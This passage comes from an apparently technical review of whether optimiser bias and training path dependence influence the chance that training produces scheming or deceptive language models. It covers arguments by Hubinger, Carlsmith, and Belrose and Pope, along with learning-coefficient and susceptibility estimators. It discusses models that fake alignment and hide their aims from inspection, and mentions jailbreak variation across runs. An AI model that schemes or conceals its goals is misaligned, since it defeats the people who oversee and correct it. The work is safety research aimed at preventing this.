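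He considers two ways training could produce such a model. Ordinary training might happen to give it an ambitious long-term goal, which motivates scheming once the model understands its situation. Or SGD might change the model's goals into long-term ones because that is the easiest way to increase the model's reward. This second route resembles Hubinger's. The difficulty, according to Carlsmith, is that SGD makes small changes, and each one would have to improve performance, including those that leave the model only partway to being a schemer. He also asks why it wouldn't be just as easy for SGD to make the model care directly about reward.

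Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree more about what happens when path dependence is low. Hubinger expects the simpler goals of deceptive models to outweigh the extra computation they need, while Carlsmith expects the reverse. Both schemers and other models would need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer's goal would be simpler only in how it uses those concepts. Carlsmith therefore thinks scheming is more likely when path dependence is high, because a model could then acquire a suitable goal early and keep it.

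Carlsmith also complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what the word means and in what sense SGD favours it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. The theorems about optimisers concern other quantities, such as the size of the weights or the curvature of the loss, and we can't infer from these which goals have short descriptions.

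### The dispute over counting arguments

Many arguments for expecting deception rest partly on the number of goals that would lead to it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect to draw an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For scheming, the argument is that almost any long-term goal can motivate good behaviour in training, while the harmless goals that do so are much more specific. The optimiser's bias could be a strong reason to expect a harmless goal.

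Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 additions of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$$

Almost all the functions that fit the 992 training examples give wrong answers on most other pairs. If training picked one of them at random, the network would fail on new additions, but real networks generalise. Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. They also reject the assumption that a model has a separate goal that training could set to almost anything. In their view, describing a system's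 goals is a way of summarising its behaviour.

Model A shows that counting safe and unsafe solutions establishes little unless we also know how likely training is to reach them. Suppose a solution is safe if its prediction on the new input $(0, 1)$ is between 0 and 1. The solutions form an infinite line, and almost all of it is unsafe. But when gradient descent starts from Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, 99 per cent of runs end at a safe solution. This falls to 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 1, and to 4.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10.

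In the comments on the post, Hubinger replied that a proper counting argument has to count the programs or parameter settings that implement functions, not the functions themselves, and that such a count does predict generalisation. Suppose a network is described by 20 bits. A simple rule that needs 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 32,768 settings implement it. Memorising the examples might need 15 bits, which leaves 5 free and so only 32 settings, even if each of those behaves differently on new inputs. Settings that implement the rule are therefore about a thousand times more common. The same reasoning could favour deception, because a deceptive model can have almost any goal and so needs fewer bits to specify it.

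A co-author of the post replied that training adjusts the parameters of a circuit with a fixed structure and size, so results about programs of varying length may not apply to neural networks. This is a reasonable objection to specific calculations, but randomly chosen parameters do tend to produce simple functions, so counting parameter settings can be informative. It is still unknown how many of a large model's possible parameter settings produce deceptive behaviour.

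Carlsmith replied that he uses a looser argument, which doesn't assume equal probabilities. If there are many ways for a model to end up scheming, and we don't know what training favours, we should take the possibility seriously. He compared this to guessing where someone ate in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Chinese is a sensible guess until we learn that the person prefers Mexican food. Evidence that SGD disfavours schemers would be like learning that preference, and Carlsmith said such evidence would matter much more than the philosophy of indifference.

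Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of this kind. They describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would make it difficult to carry out the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. They also note that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. The first point is less convincing for a model that writes out its reasoning, because each step can then be short. The second describes a general tendency that has exceptions, since language models can already change their answers completely when a user adds the word "not".

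They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. This isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 25 per cent, which already assumes a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation. The sides also make different assumptions about training:

| Position | Assumption about training | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, high path dependence | Making a proxy goal long-term is the quickest way to improve performance | Deception is likely |
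| Hubinger, low path dependence | A preference for short descriptions outweighs any preference for less computation | Deception is likely |
| Carlsmith, if the path matters | Training can give a model a power-seeking goal early, and the goal then persists | The most likely route to scheming |
| Carlsmith, if the path doesn't matter | The cost of extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal | Training favours models that don't scheme |
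| Belrose and Pope | Training favours shallow computation and smooth functions, and these biases work against scheming | Scheming is very unlikely |

None of them derives these assumptions from the update rule of SGD or Adam. Each side refers instead to broad patterns in how networks generalise.

### Premise 4: the effect reaches safety-relevant behaviour

The established results about optimisers concern norms, margins and curvature, but reinterpreting Model A shows how these could be connected to traits such as honesty. Suppose the model scores answers, with the first feature measuring how much a human rater will like an answer and the second how accurate it is. The training example $(2, 1)$ has both qualities. The input $(0, 1)$ is an accurate answer that the rater wouldn't particularly like. The model scores it 0.20 when trained with gradient descent, 0.33 with Adam, and 0.07 with the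 rule that multiplies each gradient component by the size of the weight. All three models fit the training data, but they give accuracy different weights.

We can't conclude from this that Adam makes language models more honest. Adam's bias depends on the choice of coordinates, and a language model has no single weight for accuracy. The shortcut experiments on real networks are more direct evidence. In them, the choice between SGD and Adam sometimes strongly affected whether a classifier relied on misleading cues. But those networks were small, and the tasks did not measure honesty.

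There is better evidence that training randomness affects safety-relevant behaviour. Chang and colleagues found that language models from different pretraining runs were vulnerable to different jailbreaks, even after identical safety training. However, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule. AISI lists as an open question which choices of optimiser and architecture most strongly favour "helpful vs deceptive behaviour".

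Some researchers avoid the term "inductive bias" because it usually refers to something much more basic than scheming. They study language models directly, asking which of several policies with similar loss a model tends to learn. In a typical experiment, they train a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and then test its behaviour broadly. They then vary the training, for instance by filtering the pretraining data or training the model to have a particular character, to see which changes alter the result. This approach could identify useful methods before anyone can explain them in terms of norms or curvature.

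### Data as a means of control

Even if the optimiser affects safety-relevant behaviour, the data may affect it much more. AISI calls data the "most accessible and acceptable lever" for shaping models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that most current alignment methods, including fine-tuning on good examples and training on human preferences, work by changing the training data. Developers can choose examples that are clearly about honesty, but nobody knows which learning rate would make a model more honest.

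Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are surprisingly effective at turning a model that only predicts text into an assistant. But they also cite research showing that safety fine-tuning is easy to undo, which suggests that it changes a model only superficially. They warn that a model's alignment may be more fragile than its abilities in unfamiliar situations.

Choosing optimisers for the solutions they produce, as Pascanu and colleagues propose, has had no comparable success with a trait like honesty. For developers who want safer models now, data are the more practical tool. But the fragility of safety fine-tuning also supports studying inductive bias, because what a model learns from examples of good behaviour depends partly on how the training process generalises.

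If developers understood the biases involved, they might be able to predict which data would have broad effects instead of testing one dataset after another. But much of the relevant bias may come from the architecture or earlier training, in which case studying the optimiser alone would not be enough.

The effects of data and optimiser can also depend on each other. In a model with a line of solutions, one more example may remove the optimiser's influence completely, as the second example did in Model A, but the influence remains if the data stay ambiguous. The most useful data for safety may therefore be examples that rule out the solutions an optimiser would otherwise favour, and developers need to know something about the optimiser to find them.

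### Premise 5: knowing the distribution would help

AISI argues that alignment requires the ability to "steer learning rather than just evaluate the final checkpoint". If developers could forecast when a model is likely to start scheming, or which learning-rate schedule leads to harmful behaviour, they could intervene before paying for the whole run. Without such forecasts, AISI says, they are building powerful systems by trial and error.

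Hubinger describes the problem as a number of bits. If training is a thousand times more likely to produce a deceptive model than an aligned one, developers are about 10 bits short and have to change the odds by a factor of a thousand. He thinks a simple method might be enough for that. If they are 10,000 bits short, they may need a fundamentally different way of training. In terms of the parameter distribution, the number is

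$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{aligned})}$$

where each probability is the share of training runs that would produce such a model. We can calculate the equivalent for Model A, with safe predictions again defined as those between 0 and 1. Starting weights with a standard deviation of 10 give odds of about 21 to 1 against a safe solution, or 4.4 bits. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 lowers the figure to 0.6 bits. AdamW eventually solves the problem from any start, because it moves every run to the safe point $(1/3, 1/3)$.

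This calculation is possible because we know which of Model A's weights are safe. For a language model, knowing the probability of every parameter setting wouldn't tell us which settings are deceptive. We would also need a way to recognise deception from a model's internal workings. Hubinger considers better tools for this the most important need in alignment. He would use them to examine models early in training, before they have any reason to hide their aims, and to understand why gradient descent makes particular changes.

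Some safety methods, such as debate, depend on the optimiser for a different reason. In debate, AI systems argue for competing answers so that a human can judge questions that would otherwise be too difficult. The proofs that such methods reward honesty assume that training has reached an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. If training stops too far from equilibrium, the guarantee doesn't hold. AISI asks whether theory could provide a way to tell whether training has converged, and whether a critical learning rate would ensure that it reaches an equilibrium in which honesty is the best strategy. This use of optimiser theory assumes nothing about deceptive alignment.

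### What path dependence would mean in practice

The value of forecasts also depends on when a model's final behaviour becomes predictable. Hebbar and Hubinger describe what high and low path dependence would mean for several safety measures:

| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Do evaluations during training remain valid? | Often, because early structures survive | Often not, because later changes can replace them |
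| Do early interventions last? | They can have large, lasting effects | Training tends to reach the same result anyway |
| Do laboratories with similar methods get similar models? | Small differences in procedure may matter | Results should be similar |
| Can engineers build in a chosen preference, such as for small circuits? | Difficult, because the order of learning matters | Possibly, because training responds to general preferences |

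They give the example of a model that answers questions honestly. Suppose developers can confirm its honesty by inspecting its internals, but only up to a certain level of ability. If path dependence is high, developers could check the model early in training, continue training it, and have some confidence that it stayed honest. If path dependence is low, the model could reorganise later in training and invalidate the check.

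Even with high path dependence, an intervention halfway through training might fail. Hebbar and Hubinger consider adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them. The training might add only a superficial correction, which later training removes. To find out whether an intervention lasts, developers would have to keep training the model and then test it again.

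If path dependence is high, a laboratory that copies a safe training procedure with small changes could get an unsafe model, so regulators might have to specify the procedure very precisely. This would matter less if the same changes also damaged the model's abilities, because the developer would notice. If path dependence is low, one laboratory's safety results are more useful to others, but if training tends to produce deceptive models, every laboratory would have the same problem.

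For safety, it would be best if training runs gave consistent results and showed early signs of how they would turn out. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether these two properties go together or conflict. Current evidence is mixed. *PolyPythias* found that final accuracy could be predicted reliably only after most of the training run, but Chang and colleagues found that the pattern of a model's safety failures persisted from pretraining through later safety training. A model's properties may therefore become fixed at different times. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post suggested that developers might choose a training process with high or low path dependence to suit their safety methods.

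### Whether theory would come in time

The first of two objections to the approach that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss is that trial and error may be enough, since machine learning reached its present abilities with little theory of generalisation. They respond with the history of steam engines. Engineers built the first ones by tinkering, but accidents at higher pressures led to government investigations and made a theory of heat necessary for safety. They add that nuclear power plants couldn't operate safely without deep theory. The comparison supports the value of theory for systems in extreme conditions, although with steam the accidents came before the theory.

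The second objection is that the necessary understanding may be impossible to achieve, in which case effort would be better spent on guardrails and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that full understanding may be impossible, but point out that researchers have already found interpretable structures inside large language models. They also note that the interior of stars once seemed beyond the reach of science.

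Even if a theory of optimiser bias is possible, it could arrive too late to help. Zhang, Zou and Cao's proof about Adam in linear classification appeared ten years after Adam, and developers have since begun to adopt newer optimisers such as Muon. AI systems could shorten the delay by doing much of the mathematics, but researchers would still have to show that a theorem's assumptions hold in large training runs. Partial results could be useful sooner. For example, a developer choosing between two learning-rate schedules only needs to know which one carries the lower risk.

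A successful theory could also speed up the development of more capable AI. AISI wants to know why certain batch sizes and learning rates work better than others, and an answer would help any developer train better models at lower cost. Researchers could reduce this risk by focusing on how training settings affect honesty or deception in models of equal ability. Even that knowledge would have commercial value, because customers want models that behave reliably in unfamiliar situations.

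## Measuring the distribution for large language models

Nobody can measure the full parameter distribution of a large language model. If we divided the range of each parameter into ten intervals, a model with only ten parameters would already have ten billion cells, and large language models have billions of parameters. But developers don't need the whole distribution. They need to know how likely training is to produce a model with a particular behaviour, such as deceiving its users. If $S$ is the set of parameter settings that behave this way and $T$ is the last training step, this probability is

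$$P(S) = \int_S p(w, T)\, dw$$

One way to estimate the probability that training produces a given behaviour is to repeat training and count how often the behaviour appears. Another is to find a few measurable quantities that predict the behaviour, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking each molecule. AISI asks which quantities could do this for neural networks, with candidates including the training loss, the learning coefficient, spectral properties of the weight matrices and the effective dimension of the representations. It also asks whether equations for these quantities could predict how a run will end, or whether the run will recover from corrupted data.

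### Bounds from repeated runs

Suppose each independent training run has probability $p$ of producing a harmful trait. The chance that none of $n$ runs shows it is $(1-p)^n$. If we observe no case in $n$ runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$ this is close to $3/n$.

| Runs, none with the trait | 95% upper bound on its probability |
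|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies to the training procedure, not to individual models, which developers can also test directly. One good run doesn't rule out that the same procedure would produce a harmful model nine times out of ten.

The formula also assumes that the test always detects the trait. If it detects only half of the harmful models, the bound from 100 clean runs rises from 3.0 to 5.9 per cent. For deception, the detection rate is unknown. Comparing two procedures takes even more runs. A developer would need about 435 runs of each procedure to show that a change lowers the trait's probability from 10 to 5 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

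Measuring a quantity that varies continuously can provide more information per run than recording only whether the run was safe. In Model A, with safe predictions between 0 and 1 and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 1.3 per cent of runs end at an unsafe solution. Ten runs will probably all be safe, which gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the unsafe rate. If we record the ten predictions, we can estimate their mean and spread and use these to calculate how often a prediction would fall below zero. Typical errors in the estimated spread would put the answer between about 0.2 and 3.5 per cent.

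This works because Model A's predictions have a Gaussian distribution. If runs fall into separate clusters, as they did for some small models trained on addition, we can't learn anything about a rare cluster from ten runs in the common one.

### Substitutes for repeated frontier runs

Developers usually train a frontier model only once because a full run is expensive. Any estimate of how its training could have turned out has to rely on cheaper experiments.

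Researchers can train small models many times, as Chang and colleagues did in their jailbreak study. Such experiments can show whether a change in data or optimiser shifts the distribution, but the size of the effect may change with scale. Small models may also lack the abilities a behaviour requires. If a model is too weak to plan a deception, finding no deception in 3,000 runs is little evidence about a more capable model. Results at several sizes would help, but extrapolating from them still assumes that nothing new appears at the next size.

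Repeatedly fine-tuning one base model takes less compute than repeating pretraining, but it misses the variation from pretraining. In the jailbreak study, with the pretraining data held fixed, the pretraining run accounted for about 1.7 times as much of the variance in the overall failure rate as the order of the safety training did. If those rough estimates are right, averaging a hundred fine-tuning runs from one base model estimates the whole procedure's average failure rate about as precisely as 1.6 fully independent runs would. For a developer who has already chosen a base model, however, the remaining uncertainty comes only from later training, and repeated fine-tuning measures that directly.

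Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, show when a behaviour appears within a run. But the 154 public checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model all come from the same run, so they count as one run in the formula above. Developers could also restart training from a checkpoint several times with different data orders. The resulting runs would probably be more alike than runs started from scratch, because Kwok and colleagues found that small perturbations have their largest effect at the very start of training.

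### Learning-coefficient curves

Since repeated runs are so expensive, some researchers try to learn more from each one by measuring the loss around the current weights. The most common measure is the learning coefficient, for which Lau and colleagues define the estimator

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\Big]$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained model. The average is over weights drawn from the density

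$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

The constant $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the sampler pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. The program draws the weights using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a minibatch version of Langevin training. This artificial distribution around one model differs from $p(w, t)$ and can't show how often other runs would end somewhere else.

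The coefficient can show changes within a training run. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated it throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They treated plateaus in the curve as boundaries between stages, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | Main change they found |
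|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicting the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learning common short phrases and using word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forming attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forming induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
| After 17,000 | None identified |

Other seeds gave similar stages. The researchers interpreted the stages after seeing the curve, so they did not predict what the model would learn. The coefficient also fell during the third stage, whereas the Bayesian theory behind the method mainly describes transitions in which the coefficient rises.

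Their second experiment is closer to a safety application. They trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Late in training, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The estimated learning coefficient fell sharply over the same period. Someone who watched only the ordinary loss would have missed the change. But a falling coefficient isn't enough to tell whether a model has become less robust or found a better general rule, so researchers would still have to examine the model.

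Urdshals, Lau and colleagues extended the measurements to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). A model with a low coefficient has more nearby weight settings with almost the same loss, so its weights should tolerate coarser rounding. They derived this prediction and tested it by reducing the number of distinct values a weight could take until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, models with higher estimated coefficients needed more values to stay within that limit, and linear fits had an $R^2$ of 0.98.

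This is good evidence that the estimates measure something real in large models, but weaker evidence that their values are correct, because both quantities increase during training and the fits leave out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues say the main limitations are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

### Known faults of the estimators

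The toy models show how the sampler's settings affect an estimate. Near a minimiser with a single curved direction of curvature $S$, the expected estimate is

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n\beta S}{n\beta S + \gamma}$$

The true learning coefficient is 1/2 at every minimiser of Models A and B. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$ for related measurements on the three-million-parameter model. With these settings, the estimate is 0.17 for Model A, and for Model B it is 0.08 at $(1, 1)$ and 0.45 at $(10, 0.1)$. The estimate therefore depends on sharpness, unlike the learning coefficient itself. Weakening the pull to $\gamma = 1$ raises Model A's estimate to 0.497.

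In a real network, a weak pull causes a different problem, which is that the sampler can leave the neighbourhood of the trained weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* measured one trained model at many settings and found that the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of $\gamma$. Estimates for different models can therefore be meaningfully compared only at the same settings, and their absolute values are hard to interpret.

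The usual convergence guarantees for SGLD also don't cover this use. They assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) proved in *From Global to Local* that deep linear networks violate this assumption. They then tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, whose true coefficients they could calculate. Samplers that rescale each parameter's step, as Adam does, gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. But these samplers overestimated the coefficient at less degenerate solutions, while plain SGLD underestimated it at the most degenerate ones.

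Ordinary language models have no known true values to check estimates against. When Hitchcock and Hoogland measured attention heads in a four-layer language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates with no obvious warning. The recommended sampler, SGLD with the rescaling from RMSProp, failed visibly when its steps were too large. Researchers still choose the settings by judgement. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the main check as inspecting plots of the loss during sampling to see whether it rises and then levels off.

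In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a more demanding test by comparing the measurements with a known mechanism. They studied how the one-billion-parameter Pythia model closes nested brackets, and identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and other components by switching off parts of the network. They then measured the loss around all 144 of the model's components at all 154 checkpoints.

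Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A pull on the weights strong enough to prevent this made the result depend very little on the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore drew their own samples from a region where the predictions barely changed. There, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. At one setting, the correction from higher-order terms was 0.03 per cent of the estimate. There was no clear gap between large and small curvatures, so the estimated number of constrained directions kept growing as the sampler gave the loss more weight.

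Across training, changes in a component's average curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect on the task. Most of this was a trend common to the whole model, since pairing each component's curvature with the median effect of all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between components' estimated coefficients and their importance was 0.64 on the artificial brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The second comparison is less direct because the researchers had not identified the circuit for natural text, but a warning system for real models would have to work on such text.

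### Susceptibilities and the choice of data

The same sampling method can estimate how a model would respond to a change in its training data. For an observable $\phi$, which is any measurable function of the weights, the susceptibility to a training example $x$ is

$$\chi_x(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\; \ell_x(w) - L(w)\big]$$

where $\ell_x$ is the loss on that example and the covariance is over the sampled weights. If $\phi$ tends to be high where $\ell_x$ is low, giving $x$ more weight raises the average of $\phi$.

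Let $\phi$ be Model A's prediction on $(0, 1)$, measured around the solution $(0.4, 0.2)$ with $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 1$. Let $x$ be the second example from earlier, with features $(1, 0)$ and target 0.5. The formula predicts that moving 1 per cent of the training weight to this example will lower the average prediction by 0.012, and the exact drop is 0.011. For 10 per cent, the formula predicts a drop of 0.12, but the exact drop is 0.07. Susceptibilities are derivatives, so predictions made from them become less accurate as the change in the data grows.

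*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method for language models and used it to separate groups of attention heads with known functions in a three-million-parameter transformer. Its main stated limitation is sampling quality. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens, such as grammatical patterns and mathematical notation. Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a different interpretability method.

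These studies describe existing models, whereas Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used susceptibilities to choose new training data and predicted the effects before retraining. In the three-million-parameter model, they multiplied the loss weight of tokens associated with the induction circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models for each value. As predicted, removing these tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and giving them more weight made the heads appear earlier. One might have guessed this without the theory, because the tokens were mostly repeated sequences of the kind induction heads predict.

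In a second, harder test, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules. One accepts only correctly nested strings, and the other accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The data contained no strings that distinguish the rules, such as "))((". Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to design two new datasets that also fitted both rules, then trained 100 models on each of these and 100 on the original.

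| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on strings that distinguish the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Favour the counting rule | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Favour the nesting rule | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means a model learned the nesting rule, and an accuracy near 0 means it learned the counting rule. Both datasets moved the results in the intended direction. With the first dataset, all 100 models learned the counting rule. These runs combined ten seeds with ten orders of the data. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the probability of the nesting rule would be 3 per cent. If the seed alone determined the rule, there would be only ten independent trials, and the bound would be 26 per cent.

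The mechanism did not always match the prediction. The "almost equal" strings were predicted to raise the learning coefficient of the counting solution, but the coefficient fell for both solutions, and fell more for the nesting one. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction. Their method also assumes that SGD favours the same solutions as a Bayesian posterior, which they call a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

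*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) scaled the method up to a reward model with nine billion parameters. A reward model scores answers to train another model, and this one gave higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs and retrained the model with five seeds. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where the wrong answer had the higher-scoring style, but fell by 14.0 points where the right answer did, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

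This shows that the method can change a large model's behaviour, but it is a weak test of advance prediction because the researchers chose the target and the strength of the change by trying several options on the same benchmark. The change also had a side effect. On safe requests that a model should answer, accuracy on the easy comparisons fell by 44 points. The researchers traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the explanation with a further experiment. A developer could use this kind of tracing to repair a dataset, even without a way to calculate the distribution of trained models.

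### From small-model theory to large-scale training

Many results about optimisers isolate one feature of training, while a large run combines many that theory doesn't yet explain. AISI lists several of them:

- whether minibatch noise helps training or merely saves computation
- what momentum and other features of modern optimisers do
- why some batch sizes, learning rates and schedules work better than others
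- why batch and layer normalisation are so effective
- why networks can be trained to work with heavily rounded weights
- why a few activations become far larger than the rest

AISI wants either a good theory of each practice or reasonable assurance that the gap doesn't matter. An effect may be important in a small model but negligible in a large one, or the reverse.

Many theorems describe where training would eventually end, but language-model training usually stops earlier. In Model A, for example, a thousand steps of AdamW at $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ remove only about 10 per cent of the starting difference between the weights. The learning coefficient has a similar problem because its definition requires a local minimum. Hoogland and colleagues still applied its estimator throughout training, and got stable values when the pull towards the current weights was strong enough.

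Learning rates also change during training, usually rising during a warm-up and then falling. Cutting $\eta$ to a tenth raises the sharpness limit for full-batch gradient descent tenfold and makes the drift from label noise a hundred times slower. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the total drift is about a third of what it would be at a constant learning rate, provided the rate of drift depends only on $\eta$. Two runs with the same peak learning rate but different schedules can therefore have quite different biases.

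Normalisation, momentum and weight decay interact as well. Suppose a normalisation step follows a layer, so that multiplying the layer's weights by a constant doesn't change the output. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weights $w$ and has size $G/\lVert w\rVert$ for some $G$. Each SGD step lengthens $w$ slightly and weight decay shortens it. If $G$ is steady, the two effects balance when

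$$2\eta\lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 = \frac{\eta^2 G^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

At that point, each step turns the weights through an angle of about

$$\frac{\eta G}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

For $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this angle is 0.014 radians, or 0.8 degrees. In such a layer, weight decay mainly controls how fast the function changes, so we can infer little about which function the layer computes from Xie and Li's limit on the size of AdamW's weights. Momentum complicates the balance further by combining gradients from several steps.

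A theory of large training runs doesn't have to include every such detail. But researchers need experiments that remove or vary one practice at a time to find out which details they can ignore.

### Optimiser bias in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training data therefore change as the model changes. One of the open questions AISI lists is how to extend theories of ordinary training to reinforcement learning.

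A small example shows how this can affect the choice between equally good solutions. Suppose a model gives three possible answers to a prompt with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the third earns nothing. If the only parameters are the three logits, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, the average gradient that raises the reward has components

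$$\pi_i\,(R_i - \bar R)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, $R_i$ its reward and $\bar R$ the average reward. Both correct answers become more likely. But the model tries the first answer three times as often as the second, so the logit of the first rises three times as fast. With small gradient steps, by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1 per cent, the first answer has a probability of 95 per cent and the second only 4 per cent.

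Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, raises both logits by the same amount, so the ratio between the two correct answers stays at three to one and they end at about 74 and 25 per cent. Both methods earn the same reward, but gradient descent nearly eliminates one of the correct answers. Supervised training on equal numbers of both would move the model towards equal shares. The example uses exact averages and separate parameters for each answer, so it doesn't establish that SGD reduces variety in real language models. It shows that the result can depend on both the optimiser and the probabilities the model gave each answer before reinforcement learning.

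*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SGD can replace Adam at this stage by training three language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The table gives average scores on six mathematics and science tests, with answers limited to 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Answer limit | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
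| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 |

SGD with a much larger learning rate did about as well as AdamW. Most of the differences are too small to show that either optimizer is better, since two of the tests have only 30 questions each. In a separate experiment on programming problems, SGD had a larger lead of more than eight points. The overall result is surprising because SGD usually performs poorly in supervised training of large transformers.

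Mukherjee and colleagues offer two explanations. Adam's rescaling matters most when gradient sizes differ widely between parameters, and the spread in its denominators was about 22 times larger in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. Momentum helps when successive gradients point in similar directions, and the cosine similarity between the accumulated momentum and the next gradient was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning but almost zero in reinforcement learning.

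The two optimisers reached similar scores but changed the weights very differently. In mathematics training of the larger Qwen model, AdamW changed 8.7 per cent of the parameters and SGD about 0.01 per cent. Across all the experiments, SGD never changed more than 0.46 per cent. SGD's updates also had much lower rank than AdamW's. Storing weights at low precision can round away very small updates, so these counts may understate how many weights the gradient acted on.

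Some 2025 studies suggest that reinforcement learning itself favours solutions close to the original model. Mukherjee et al. report that Shenfeld et al. and Chu et al. found that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, and that Chen et al. attributed this to models forgetting less when they learn from their own answers. Zhu et al. found that reinforcement learning updates mostly avoid the principal directions of the weight matrices and hardly change their singular values.

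If SGD changes even fewer weights than AdamW, it might also preserve more of the original model's behaviour. This could be good or bad for safety, depending on whether developers want to keep or remove that behaviour. The benchmark scores don't show whether SGD preserves more of it. Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of one base model with each optimiser until they earn the same reward, then comparing their honesty and refusals on prompts outside the training tasks.
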